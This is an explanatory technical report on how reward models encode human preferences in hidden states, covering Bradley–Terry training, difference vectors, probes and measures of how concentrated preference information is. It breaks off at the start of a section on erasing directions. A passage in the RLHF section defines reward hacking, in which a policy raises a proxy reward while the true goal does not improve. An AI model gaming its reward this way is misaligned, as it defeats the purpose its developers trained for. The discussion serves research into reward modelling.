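# Concentration of preference information in language model representations, and what it may mean for reward models

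## How a reward model reads preferences from hidden states

A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number for a piece of text instead of predicting the next word. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person has marked the better one, until preferred responses tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. They then use this number, called the reward, in place of human judgement when training a chatbot, because asking a person about every response would be far too slow. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits this method with the success of ChatGPT's release.

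A reward model uses a single learned set of weights to turn a vector of several thousand activations into one number, the reward. The information that separates good responses from bad ones may lie along a few directions in the activation space or be spread over many. The field has no settled name for this property, so this report uses the descriptive label "concentration". The evidence comes from several areas of research, mostly from studies designed to answer other questions.

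### From a response to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes a vector of activations called the hidden state. In an ordinary language model, the last component turns the final hidden state into one score per vocabulary entry. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* puts the number of scores at about 50,000. To build a reward model, developers replace this component with a scalar head, which is a weight vector w with as many entries as the hidden state h. The reward is the dot product r = w·h, usually with a constant b added. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a public reward model described in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), h has 4,096 entries.

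Each token in a response has a hidden state, but the standard design uses only the last one, usually at the marker that ends the sequence. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the usual recipe discards the outputs at all other tokens, both in training and in use. The design uses the last hidden state because these models process text from left to right, so only that state can depend on the whole response.

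Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", the chosen response is "Canberra", the rejected one is "Sydney", and hidden states have three entries instead of thousands. If the final hidden state is h = (2, 1, 0) for the chosen response and h = (1, 1, 1) for the rejected one, and the head is w = (1, 0.5, −0.5), then the chosen response scores 2 + 0.5 − 0 = 2.5 and the rejected one scores 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0.

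The Bradley–Terry model turns these scores into a probability. It gives each response a positive strength s and sets the chance that the first of two responses wins at s₁/(s₁ + s₂). With s = eʳ, this becomes

P(chosen wins) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here the gap is 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 102.5 and 101 would give the same result. A reward of 2.5 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the reward of another response to the same prompt.

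The formula greatly simplifies preferences by placing all responses to a prompt on one scale and treating disagreement between people as noise. Disagreement is common. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the labellers whose comparisons trained the reward model agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If two groups of labellers consistently want different things, a single Bradley–Terry score can only fit a compromise between them.

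### The loss depends on a difference

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the human verdict:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

In the example the loss is 0.20. Had the labeller preferred "Sydney", the same scores would have produced a loss of 1.70, and two equal scores always produce 0.69. Because the same w multiplies both hidden states, the gap in reward simplifies:

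r(chosen) − r(rejected) = w·(h(chosen) − h(rejected)).

The vector in brackets is the difference vector, here (1, 0, −1). The constant b has cancelled, and so has the second coordinate, which was 1 for both responses and might encode, say, that the conversation concerns Australia. Anything the two hidden states share has no effect on the loss, however large it is. The difference vector, rather than either response's hidden state, is therefore the natural place to look for preference information.

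When the head is trained, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of the difference vector to w. The multiple is proportional to the error, which is 0.18 in the example and would be 0.82 if the label were reversed. If the head starts at zero and the rest of the network stays fixed, w is always a weighted sum of difference vectors, so it cannot point in any direction along which no pair differs. Developers normally train the rest of the network too, so the difference vectors change during training, but the identity above holds at every step.

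The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, so each ranking yields between 6 and 36 comparisons. The team found that shuffling these comparisons into one dataset made the reward model overfit, because comparisons from the same prompt are so strongly correlated. This correlation is visible in the difference vectors, and it affects any later count of directions. For responses A, B and C, the vector from A to C is the sum of those from A to B and from B to C, so the 36 difference vectors from nine responses span at most eight dimensions.

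### What the reward is for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. In the third step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the language model's weights are adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely. The model being trained in this step is called the policy. Its objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. This penalty is needed because the reward model learned from text that the starting model wrote. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the text on which the reward is accurate and preserves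 variety in the responses.

Without such a restraint, and sometimes with it, a policy can end in reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the thing it stands for does not improve. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if there are two policies such that the first scores higher on the proxy and the second scores higher on the true reward. Its example is a robot cleaning a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner values these at 1 and 2. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is not hackable, because it never ranks two cleaning plans in the opposite order from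 the owner. Whether leaving something out of a reward is harmful therefore depends on the combined weight of the parts left out.

The definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one on the behaviour of some starting policy. Hacking occurs when optimisation breaks this correlation and leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. This definition fits RLHF better because a reward model usually tracks human judgement on ordinary responses.

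*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes reward hacking to compression. A reward model reduces many-dimensional human aims to a single number, so responses of very different quality can receive the same score, which strong optimisation then exploits. This plausibly explains why reward hacking is possible, but it cannot by itself explain why one reward model would be easier to exploit than another, since every scalar head compresses its input to one number.

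Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the best policy for the RLHF objective above, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving for r gives β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, leaving a loss on the policy's own probabilities. With β = 0.1, a policy that has raised the log-probability of "Canberra" by 6 and lowered that of "Sydney" by 9 has an implicit reward gap of 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, as in the example above. A DPO model has no scalar head, and its implicit reward is a sum over all the tokens of a response, so there is no vector w to extract and inspect. One can still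 compute the difference between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses.

### Reading information out of hidden states

When a model has no reward head, researchers study what its hidden states contain by fitting a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that predicts some label from the hidden states while the model stays fixed. A scalar head on a frozen network is such a probe, a logistic regression on difference vectors.

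A probe's accuracy depends heavily on how the researcher labels the information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes a small GPT model trained on records of Othello games. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62–75% accurate. Relabelling the stones as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, raised accuracy to 99%. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong label.

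A successful probe shows that the information is available, but the model may compute its output from something else. Nadaf found a gap of this kind in two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. He measured how much each component contributes along w, then swapped the component's activations between the preferred and dispreferred responses and recorded the change in reward. Across about 695 pairs per model, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM, so the components that contributed most along w were generally not the ones whose replacement changed the reward most.

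The direction that a probe finds may also differ from the direction in which the model stores the feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with two features, "cat" and "happy". If the model adds (1, 0) to the hidden state for "cat" and (1, 1) for "happy", the probe that isolates "cat" is (1, −1), because it must cancel the contribution from "happy". For the same reason, w can point well away from the direction in which chosen and rejected responses differ on average.

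Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders do not require a label in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is active and try to name it. In a reward model, the dot product of w with a feature's direction gives the amount by which one unit of that feature raises or lowers the reward, at least when the dictionary describes the final hidden state. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* reports an early trial on a reward model of about 7 billion parameters, with 32,000 features at each of six layers. Removing a feature that was active on the phrase "I don't know" raised the reward of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. However, the features did not account for all of the reward differences, and the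 dictionaries for later layers were worse than those for early ones.

All these tools work best if neural networks represent features as directions in the space of activations, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. For instance, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two dimensions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for Transformer language models, the type discussed here, but finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some features well. The weak version is hard to refute but uninformative, because any failure can count as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore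 want each claim to specify a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset, and claims about preferences should meet the same standard. For example, people may dislike both answers that are too short and answers that are too long. A linear score on length can't express that preference unless the network has already recoded length as distance from the ideal.

The theoretical arguments for linear directions apply to the final layer, where the scalar head gets its input, but experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

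### One direction by construction

A scalar head is a single direction regardless of its training data. Some reward models have larger heads. ArmoRM, for example, scores 19 objectives and weights them according to the prompt. But 19 weight vectors may not capture 19 separate kinds of information, since they could all point in nearly the same direction.

Two hypothetical models both use the earlier head, w = (1, 0.5, −0.5). In the first, the difference vectors for comparisons about accuracy, brevity and courtesy are all (1.5, 0, 0). In the second, they are at right angles to one another: (1.5, 0, 0) for accuracy, (0, 3, 0) for brevity and (0, 0, −3) for courtesy. Every one of these vectors gives a reward gap of 1.5, a probability of 0.82 and a loss of 0.20, so the models have the same accuracy on these comparisons. But the preference information lies on one line in the first model and occupies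 three dimensions in the second. Telling the models apart requires examining the difference vectors themselves.

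## What it means for preference information to be concentrated

The label "concentration" has other uses. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, use it for a training method that makes harmful and harmless content easier to separate. Applied to preferences, it can stand for three claims:

- A few directions carry most of the variance of the difference vectors.
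- A few directions are enough to predict which response people preferred.
- Changing the hidden state along a few directions changes what the model does.

Each claim can be true while the others are false.

### Variance, prediction and causal effect

The variance claim describes how responses differ and does not depend on which ones people preferred. To test it, a researcher averages the matrix δδᵀ over all pairs, where δ is a pair's difference vector, and computes the eigenvalues of the average. Each eigenvalue gives the variance, measured around zero, along one direction. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns δ into −δ but leaves δδᵀ unchanged, so reversing half the labels at random would not change how concentrated the variance is.

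Suppose that difference vectors vary along two directions. Along the first, which might encode length, the average difference is 0 and the standard deviation is 10. Along the second, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1. The first direction accounts for 98% of the mean squared difference but predicts the preferred response no better than chance. The second accounts for 2% but predicts it correctly 84% of the time if differences along it are normally distributed.

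In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) found a milder gap of this kind in real data. They used a language model to name the dimensions on which options in a domain differ, such as emotional depth for films, and fitted a direction to each dimension in a text-embedding model. For both films and moral dilemmas, ten named directions captured about 15% of the variance, roughly half as much as the ten directions of greatest variance. The named directions predicted people's choices better than the high-variance ones on dilemmas and about equally well on films, with about 450 people in each domain.

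Researchers test the causal claim by adding a multiple α of a direction v to the hidden state (steering) and recording the change in output. This test is uninformative at the input to a scalar head, where the reward must change by α(w·v) whatever v represents. Nadaf steered Skywork along six directions, including agreement, verbosity and helpfulness, and the reward rose linearly with α. His reported slopes were all between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine between v and w, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Steering therefore added little information beyond the cosine.

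Interventions at earlier layers of the network can also give misleading results. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a direction that is the sum of two unrelated parts. One part varies with the concept but has no effect on the output, and the other affects the output but does not normally vary with the concept. Replacing the activation along the combined direction changes the model's behaviour as expected, even though the model does not use that direction in its own computation.

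Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, measured all three properties on a single axis. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed 175 value statements, for example on abortion. At layer 28 of 48, the direction of greatest variance accounted for 26.3% of the variance in hidden states and correlated at 0.89 with the model's verdict. No other component they examined correlated with it above 0.3. Steering along this axis also changed whether the model classified news headlines as positive or negative. This shows that the three kinds of concentration can coincide, but the verdicts were the model's own rather than people's. The team had also balanced the statements between support and opposition, which by itself increases the share of variance related to the verdict.

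Preference information can also be concentrated in a few layers, which is different from being concentrated in a few directions. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, replaced the activations of Llama-3.2-1B with those of its instruction-tuned version, one layer at a time, and found most of the effect in the middle layers. Replacing a whole layer changes every direction in it, so this cannot show how many directions matter. He tested that separately by transplanting only the four largest components of the tuned activations at one layer, which reproduced the full effect. The evidence is weak because it comes from one pair of small models and 80 comparisons.

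Which layer seems to matter also depends on the method. Nadaf found that, on one helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last layer's feed-forward block contributed most along w, but swapping the first layer's block changed the reward most. The reward head reads only the last token, so all the preference information it uses has to end up there, whether it occupies one direction or many.

### Sufficiency and necessity

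A set of directions is sufficient if it carries the preference information on its own, and necessary if none of that information remains without it. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, can test for both properties. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying from a run with a behaviour into a run without it shows what is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way shows what is necessary to maintain it. With probes, a researcher tests sufficiency by keeping only the chosen directions, and necessity by removing them and fitting a new probe to what is left.

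The two tests can give very different results. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) identifies a direction in Qwen3-4B that runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotion. A probe for the sentiment of short texts reached an AUC of 0.909 on the full hidden states. (The AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) With the emotion direction removed, a new probe still reached 0.907, so almost all the information a probe needs is available outside that direction, even though the direction itself carries sentiment.

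Some biases in reward models, by contrast, appear to be concentrated mostly in a single direction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that probes for length, expressions of uncertainty and answer position reached AUCs of up to 1.00. Removing one direction generally left little for a new probe to detect, although in one 0.6-billion-parameter model a new probe for length still reached an AUC of 0.770.

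### Why one label always yields one direction

A researcher cannot tell whether preference information is concentrated by pooling all the comparisons in a dataset, fitting a linear probe to the difference vectors and finding that one direction predicts 70% of people's choices. A linear probe, like a scalar head, uses one direction however widely the model has spread the information.

Testing whether a direction is necessary for predicting a label does not show that the information is concentrated either. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a method for erasing a label from hidden states. It counts the erasure as successful when no linear predictor does better than one that ignores the hidden state, a condition it calls "linear guardedness". *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that for a label with two values, this condition holds exactly when the average hidden state is the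 same for both. The two averages differ by a single vector, so the method never has to remove more than one direction for such a label. Erasing the emotion axis in Qwen3-4B left sentiment readable because the axis came from stories about emotions, not from the sentiment labels.

Erasing a label across a pooled dataset can still leave it detectable within subgroups. He and colleagues erased information about whether patients had a chest tube from embeddings of chest X-rays. A linear probe fitted to the same data could no longer predict tube status across all patients, but tube status remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Pooling preferences can hide separate directions in the same way, so it is more informative to test whether different contexts use the same direction. A context here is a group of comparisons that share a domain, an attribute or a set of annotators.

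### Comparing contexts

For each context c, let m_c be the average of its difference vectors. Averaging keeps what consistently separates chosen from rejected responses, while variation unrelated to the verdict tends to cancel. These averages form the rows of a matrix M with one row per context. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of MᵀM, the participation ratio is

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes this ratio as a softer version of rank. If n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is n, and shrinking one of the n gives a value between n − 1 and n. When every row has length 1, the ratio is one divided by the average squared cosine between rows, counting each row's cosine with itself. When lengths differ, long rows dominate, so one row of length 10 and three of length 1, all at right angles, give a ratio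 of only 1.06.

Analyses of variance usually begin by subtracting the average row from each row, which is called centring. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) centres its text embeddings to measure their spread around the mean, and notes that the mean direction would otherwise dominate. For preferences, the goal is to measure the shared direction, so the matrix should stay uncentred. For example, if four rows each consist of the same unit vector plus 0.1 in a direction of their own, the uncentred ratio is just over 1, as it should be for nearly identical rows. The centred ratio is 3, because centring leaves only the small deviations.

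### An example with four contexts

Suppose there are four contexts, and the difference vectors in each context c have a mean m_c of length 1, with normal noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. For a head w of length 1, the reward gap in context c has mean w·m_c and standard deviation 1, so the head ranks a fraction Φ(w·m_c) of pairs correctly, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

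If all four means point in the same direction, the only non-zero eigenvalue is 4 and the participation ratio is 16/16 = 1. A head w along that direction has w·m_c = 1 for all four means and is correct Φ(1) ≈ 84% of the time.

If the four means are at right angles, there are four eigenvalues of 1 and the ratio is 16/4 = 4. A head that weights the contexts equally is w = (½, ½, ½, ½) in the coordinates of the four means. Then w·m_c is ½ in every context, and the head is right Φ(½) = 69% of the time. No other single head does better on average. For example, a head aligned with one context's mean would be right 84% of the time in that context and 50% in the others, for an average of 59%. Four separate heads, one for each context, would be right 84% of the time in every context.

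| Arrangement of the four means | Participation ratio | One equally weighted head | Separate heads | Separate heads after removing the pooled mean direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1 | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| Cosine of 0.5 between each pair | 2.3 | 79% | 84% | 73% |
| At right angles | 4 | 69% | 84% | 81% |
| Two opposed to the other two | 1 | 50% | 84% | 84% (the pooled mean is zero) |

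The last column gives the informative version of the necessity test. When the means are at right angles, removing the one direction a pooled probe can use lowers the separate heads' accuracy by only three percentage points.

Concentration can thus help a scalar reward model, because its single head can work well in every context only if the contexts share a direction. If they don't, the loss in accuracy depends on the strength of the signal. With mean differences of length 3, one head for four contexts with orthogonal directions would be right 93% of the time, while separate heads would be right 99.9%.

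The bottom row shows a weakness of the participation ratio, which ignores sign. Two groups with exactly opposite tastes have a ratio of 1, yet no single head can predict both groups' preferences. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, built a dataset like this from artificial users who often disagreed about the same pair of responses. A single direction for everyone was correct 52% of the time, while a separate direction for each user was correct 91% of the time. One direction that each user could weight positively or negatively reached 89%. Nearly all the preference information lay along one line, but a scalar reward model would have been almost useless because it cannot change sign between users. Reports of the ratio should therefore always include the signs of the cosines.

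### Evidence from separate contexts

The closest real counterparts to the orthogonal case come from research on whether a model's answers are correct. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) fitted a correctness probe to each of seven question-answering datasets. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probes had cosines below 0.5. The exception was the pair for two general-knowledge datasets, which had a cosine above 0.7 and transferred well between them. A single probe trained on all seven datasets performed only slightly worse than the separate probes, a smaller loss than in the worked example. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares three types of task in five models and finds no cosine above 0.31.

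These results seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, who found that their value axis aligned almost perfectly with an axis separating true from false statements about alphabetical order. But Lu and colleagues measured whether the model agreed with a statement, while the other two teams measured whether an answer was correct. A model could well represent agreement along one direction and correctness along several, and it might represent human preferences in either way.

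Eldagla and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on human preferences. They fitted one direction to each of two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, using the frozen hidden states of Skywork. The two directions had a cosine of only 0.03, but the scores they gave to response pairs correlated at 0.61. This is possible because hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others, so a small shared component can dominate both sets of scores. Even directions fitted to two halves of the same population had a cosine of 0.37, while their scores correlated at 0.92. A low cosine between fitted directions can therefore make two sets of preferences look much more different than they are. The datasets still differed somewhat, since the PRISM direction was right on 60% of Community Alignment pairs, compared with 71% for the direction fitted to that dataset.

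### Competing explanations for a shared direction

Other measurements suggest considerable overlap between preference directions. Nadaf computed directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity in Skywork and found cosines between 0.53 and 0.92. With each direction scaled to length 1, the participation ratio is between 1.1 and 2.2 out of a possible 4.

A low ratio might mean that the model has a compact representation of value that applies across domains, as the axis found by Lu and colleagues would suggest. It might also mean that the model has lost distinctions people care about. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests reward models on six dimensions of preference and concludes that they often struggle to capture several at once.

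Another explanation is a shared shortcut, a superficial property that accompanies the preferred response in every context. Eldagla and colleagues found an extreme case in the published code of an earlier method. The code formatted chosen responses as ordinary text and rejected ones as Python lists, with brackets and quotation marks. Every direction the method learned converged on the one that encoded this formatting, and accuracy on new pairs was about 98%. When the team corrected the error, accuracy fell to about 59%.

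Real shortcuts are usually harder to spot. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) studies online deliberation platforms, where participants' approval rate was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for the statements most similar to their own than for the least similar ones. The similarity might reflect shared preferences, or topic, wording and style that happen to correlate with them.

The data may also be too narrow to reveal separate directions. Eldagla and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of responses meant to differ in one named concept at a time. The resulting directions for safety and values had a cosine of 0.98, and five concepts related to quality spanned only about 1.5 effective dimensions. Skywork may represent these concepts as one, or the pairs may not have separated them, since a language model asked for an unsafe response may also write one that is worse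 in other ways.

Giving each real user in PRISM and Community Alignment an individual adjustment to the shared direction did not improve predictions. The method did recover strong artificial differences that the team added to the PRISM data, so it can detect pronounced individual tastes. The team cautions that the method may have missed tastes that are weaker or encoded in some other way.

These explanations lead to different predictions. A shared value should survive when the chosen and rejected responses match in length and format, and should carry over to new contexts. A shortcut should disappear once the responses match in the property it depends on. If the data are too narrow, the participation ratio should rise as the comparisons become more varied.

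## Computing concentration in a model before it is trained further

A shared value, a shortcut and narrow data can all produce a low participation ratio, and so can training the network. Separating these causes requires a baseline measurement made while the weights are fixed. The procedure below combines methods developed for other purposes.

1. Choose pairs of responses with a recorded human verdict. Group them into contexts, and split them by prompt into a fitting set and a held-out set.
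2. Run the model on each prompt with each response. Save the hidden state at every layer, once at the last token and once averaged over all the tokens of the response.
3. Subtract the rejected response's hidden state from the chosen one's to get the difference vector δ. For probing, add a mirrored copy −δ with the opposite label.
4. For each layer and token position, average δδᵀ over the fitting set (the second-moment matrix) and compute its eigenvalues.
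5. Fit probes restricted to 1, 2, 4, 8 and more directions, and plot their accuracy on the held-out pairs.
6. Average δ within each context, stack the averages into the matrix M, and compute its participation ratio and the cosines between its rows.
7. Erase directions from the difference vectors and fit new probes to what remains.
8. Add or remove a direction while the model is running, and record how its output changes.

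The split is by prompt because comparisons that share a prompt are strongly correlated. Every δ points from the rejected response to the chosen one, so step 3 adds mirrored copies to give the classifier a second class. With the copies included, the vectors average to zero, so their covariance matrix equals their second-moment matrix. Storing 10,000 pairs from a model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer takes about 10 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

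The last token's hidden state is the obvious one to use, because a reward head would read it. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues) also uses it. Before preference training, however, the model uses that state to predict what follows the response, and it may not yet summarise how good the response was. The average of the hidden states over the response's tokens can contain information that later training would move to the last token.

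### Summarising the spectrum

Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues from step 4, and let pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλ be each one's share of the total. Several measures summarize these shares as a single number, and they can give very different values. The last column of the table gives the value of each measure for a spectrum in which one direction has half of the total and 1,000 others split the rest equally.

| Measure | Formula | Value |
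|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | Σλᵢ / λ₁ = 1/p₁ | 2 |
| Participation ratio | (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² = 1/Σpᵢ² | 4 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) | 63 |
| RankMe | the same, with pᵢ = √λᵢ / Σ√λ | 928 |
| Decay exponent α | slope of the fit λᵢ ∝ i^(−α) | 0 from the 10th eigenvalue on |

The differences come from how much weight each measure gives to small eigenvalues. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, place the effective rank and the participation ratio in one family,

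R_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)).

The effective rank is the limit of R_q as q approaches 1, the participation ratio is R_q at q = 2, and the stable rank, 1/p₁, is the limit as q goes to infinity. Raising q gives more weight to the leading directions and never increases R_q, so the stable rank is at most the participation ratio, which is at most the effective rank. All three equal K when K eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) uses this case to compare the participation ratio with the effective rank.

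The gap between measures also appears in real models. Jha and Reagen trained small GPT-2 models with feed-forward layers of different widths. With the common AdamW optimiser, the effective rank of these layers' activations grew as width to the power 0.66, and the participation ratio grew as width to the power 0.29. Doubling the width therefore raised the effective rank by about 58% and the participation ratio by about 22%. A study that reported only one of these measures could describe the extra width as well used or as mostly idle, depending on which measure it reported.

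The stable rank depends only on the size of the largest eigenvalue relative to the total, so it can't distinguish a spectrum with two equal eigenvalues from one with a large eigenvalue and many tiny ones that add up to the same size. Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022) point out in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* that small perturbations of a matrix barely change its stable rank but can completely change its ordinary rank.

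Some of these names also refer to more than one formula, so readers need the formula to interpret a reported value. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) computes its measure from the singular values of the data matrix, which are proportional to √λᵢ. Li and colleagues use the name RankMe for the version with eigenvalues, which the table lists as the effective rank. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) computes the stable rank of the covariance matrix, Σλᵢ²/λ₁², which gives 1.001 instead of 2 for the spectrum in the table.

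The decay exponent, α, describes how quickly the eigenvalues fall. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) finds that the spectra of intermediate layers in several kinds of image network follow a power law, and that networks with α near 1 tend to do better on later tasks. To estimate α, researchers plot the eigenvalues on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line, so the result depends on which eigenvalues they include. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) start from the tenth eigenvalue in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*. This is reasonable for describing the bulk of a spectrum, but it leaves out the nine largest eigenvalues. For the spectrum in the table, this gives α = 0, or no decay, although one direction has half of the total.

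Researchers proposed RankMe and the decay exponent to judge the general quality of a representation without labels, and have used the stable rank for the same purpose. All three are imperfect even for that. Arputharaj and colleagues tested them on 260 vision models and found that the reliability of every measure varied with the architecture and the training objective. Garrido and colleagues advise using RankMe only to compare runs of the same training method. Similar caution applies to the participation ratio. Values of 20 in one model and 40 in another are weak evidence of a meaningful difference, and the variance may also be unrelated to preferences.

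### Variance is not preference signal

A spectrum can be badly misleading, as adding a third axis to the earlier example of a high-variance direction shows. Suppose the noise in the difference vectors has variances of 100, 1 and 1 along three axes, and the mean difference has length 1 and lies along axis 2. The second moment along each axis is the noise variance plus the squared mean, so the second moments are 100, 2 and 1.

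| | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean difference | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of the second moment | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Accuracy of a probe on this axis alone | 50% | 84% | 50% |

The stable rank is 1.03, the participation ratio 1.06 and the effective rank 1.16. These values describe axis 1, which contains none of the preference information. They might look correct because the preference information in this example also lies along one direction. If the noise on axis 1 fell from 100 to 1, the participation ratio would rise to 2.67 while the preference information stayed the same. The mean difference contributes only 1 of the 103 units of second moment, and no summary of the spectrum can be used to find where that unit lies.

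Li and colleagues report a similar result for language models. They kept only the ten directions of greatest variance in the hidden states and tested the models on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Pythia-1B's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 22.5%, and OLMo-2-7B's fell from 97.0% to 15.5%. Removing the directions of greatest variance instead made little difference. The experiment used hidden states and question answering, so the result may not hold for difference vectors.

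Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, used differences between the text embeddings of paired responses, across about 27,700 pairs, to predict which response three language models would prefer. The 32 directions of greatest variance reached AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67, while 32 features taken from a network trained on the models' verdicts reached 0.81 to 0.84. The high-variance directions missed much of the signal, though some of the gap may be because the trained network was nonlinear and also received the prompt.

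In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite. They computed the directions of greatest variance in difference vectors from 550,000 pairs and used each direction as a reward head. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the top direction was right 73.5% of the time in a 2-billion-parameter model and 86.9% in an 8-billion-parameter one. Reward heads trained on the same data reached 73.3% and 86.2%.

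However, those two models were already reward models. Their training had pushed chosen and rejected responses apart, which by itself increases the variance along the preference direction. The result is therefore weak evidence about a model that has had no such training. Luo and colleagues also argue mathematically that a trained head should align with an eigenvector of the second-moment matrix. They assume that the difference vectors average to zero, which removes the signal that a linear head learns from. They also leave a constant in the final equation unspecified. Its value is −1/4, which makes w = 0 the only solution.

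### Accuracy with k directions

Probes restricted to k directions connect the spectrum to the verdicts. The restriction can take two forms, which answer different questions.

In a variance-ordered curve, the researcher keeps the k directions with the largest eigenvalues and fits one probe to the coordinates along them. The curve shows how far down the spectrum the preference signal lies. In the three-axis example, accuracy is 50% at k = 1 and 84% at k = 2 and k = 3. A curve that climbs until k reaches several hundred would mean much of the signal lies in low-variance directions. It would not mean that the signal occupies several hundred dimensions, because the fitted probe is still a single direction in the space spanned by the k directions.

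A rank-restricted curve shows how many directions the contexts need between them. Here each context has its own head, but all the heads must be weighted sums of the same k directions, which the fitting procedure chooses to predict the verdicts as well as possible. Statisticians use the same restriction in reduced-rank regression. For the earlier example of four contexts whose mean differences have length 1, the best possible accuracies are:

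| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All means the same | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Means at right angles | 69% | 76% | 81% | 84% |

A flat curve is evidence of predictive concentration, and a rising curve is evidence against it. Two groups with opposite tastes also produce a flat curve, because each context can give a direction a negative weight. The signs of the weights therefore matter here too.

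The value of k at which the curve levels off can overstate the number of important directions. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, describes a model of rank 10 in which two dimensions account for 95% of the predicted variance. It recommends computing the participation ratio from the covariance of the model's predictions. For preferences, this ratio would count only dimensions that contribute to the predicted scores, so it would exclude noise like that on axis 1.

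### Erasing directions

Step 7 is the necessity test described earlier, and its result depends on how the researcher removes the directions.

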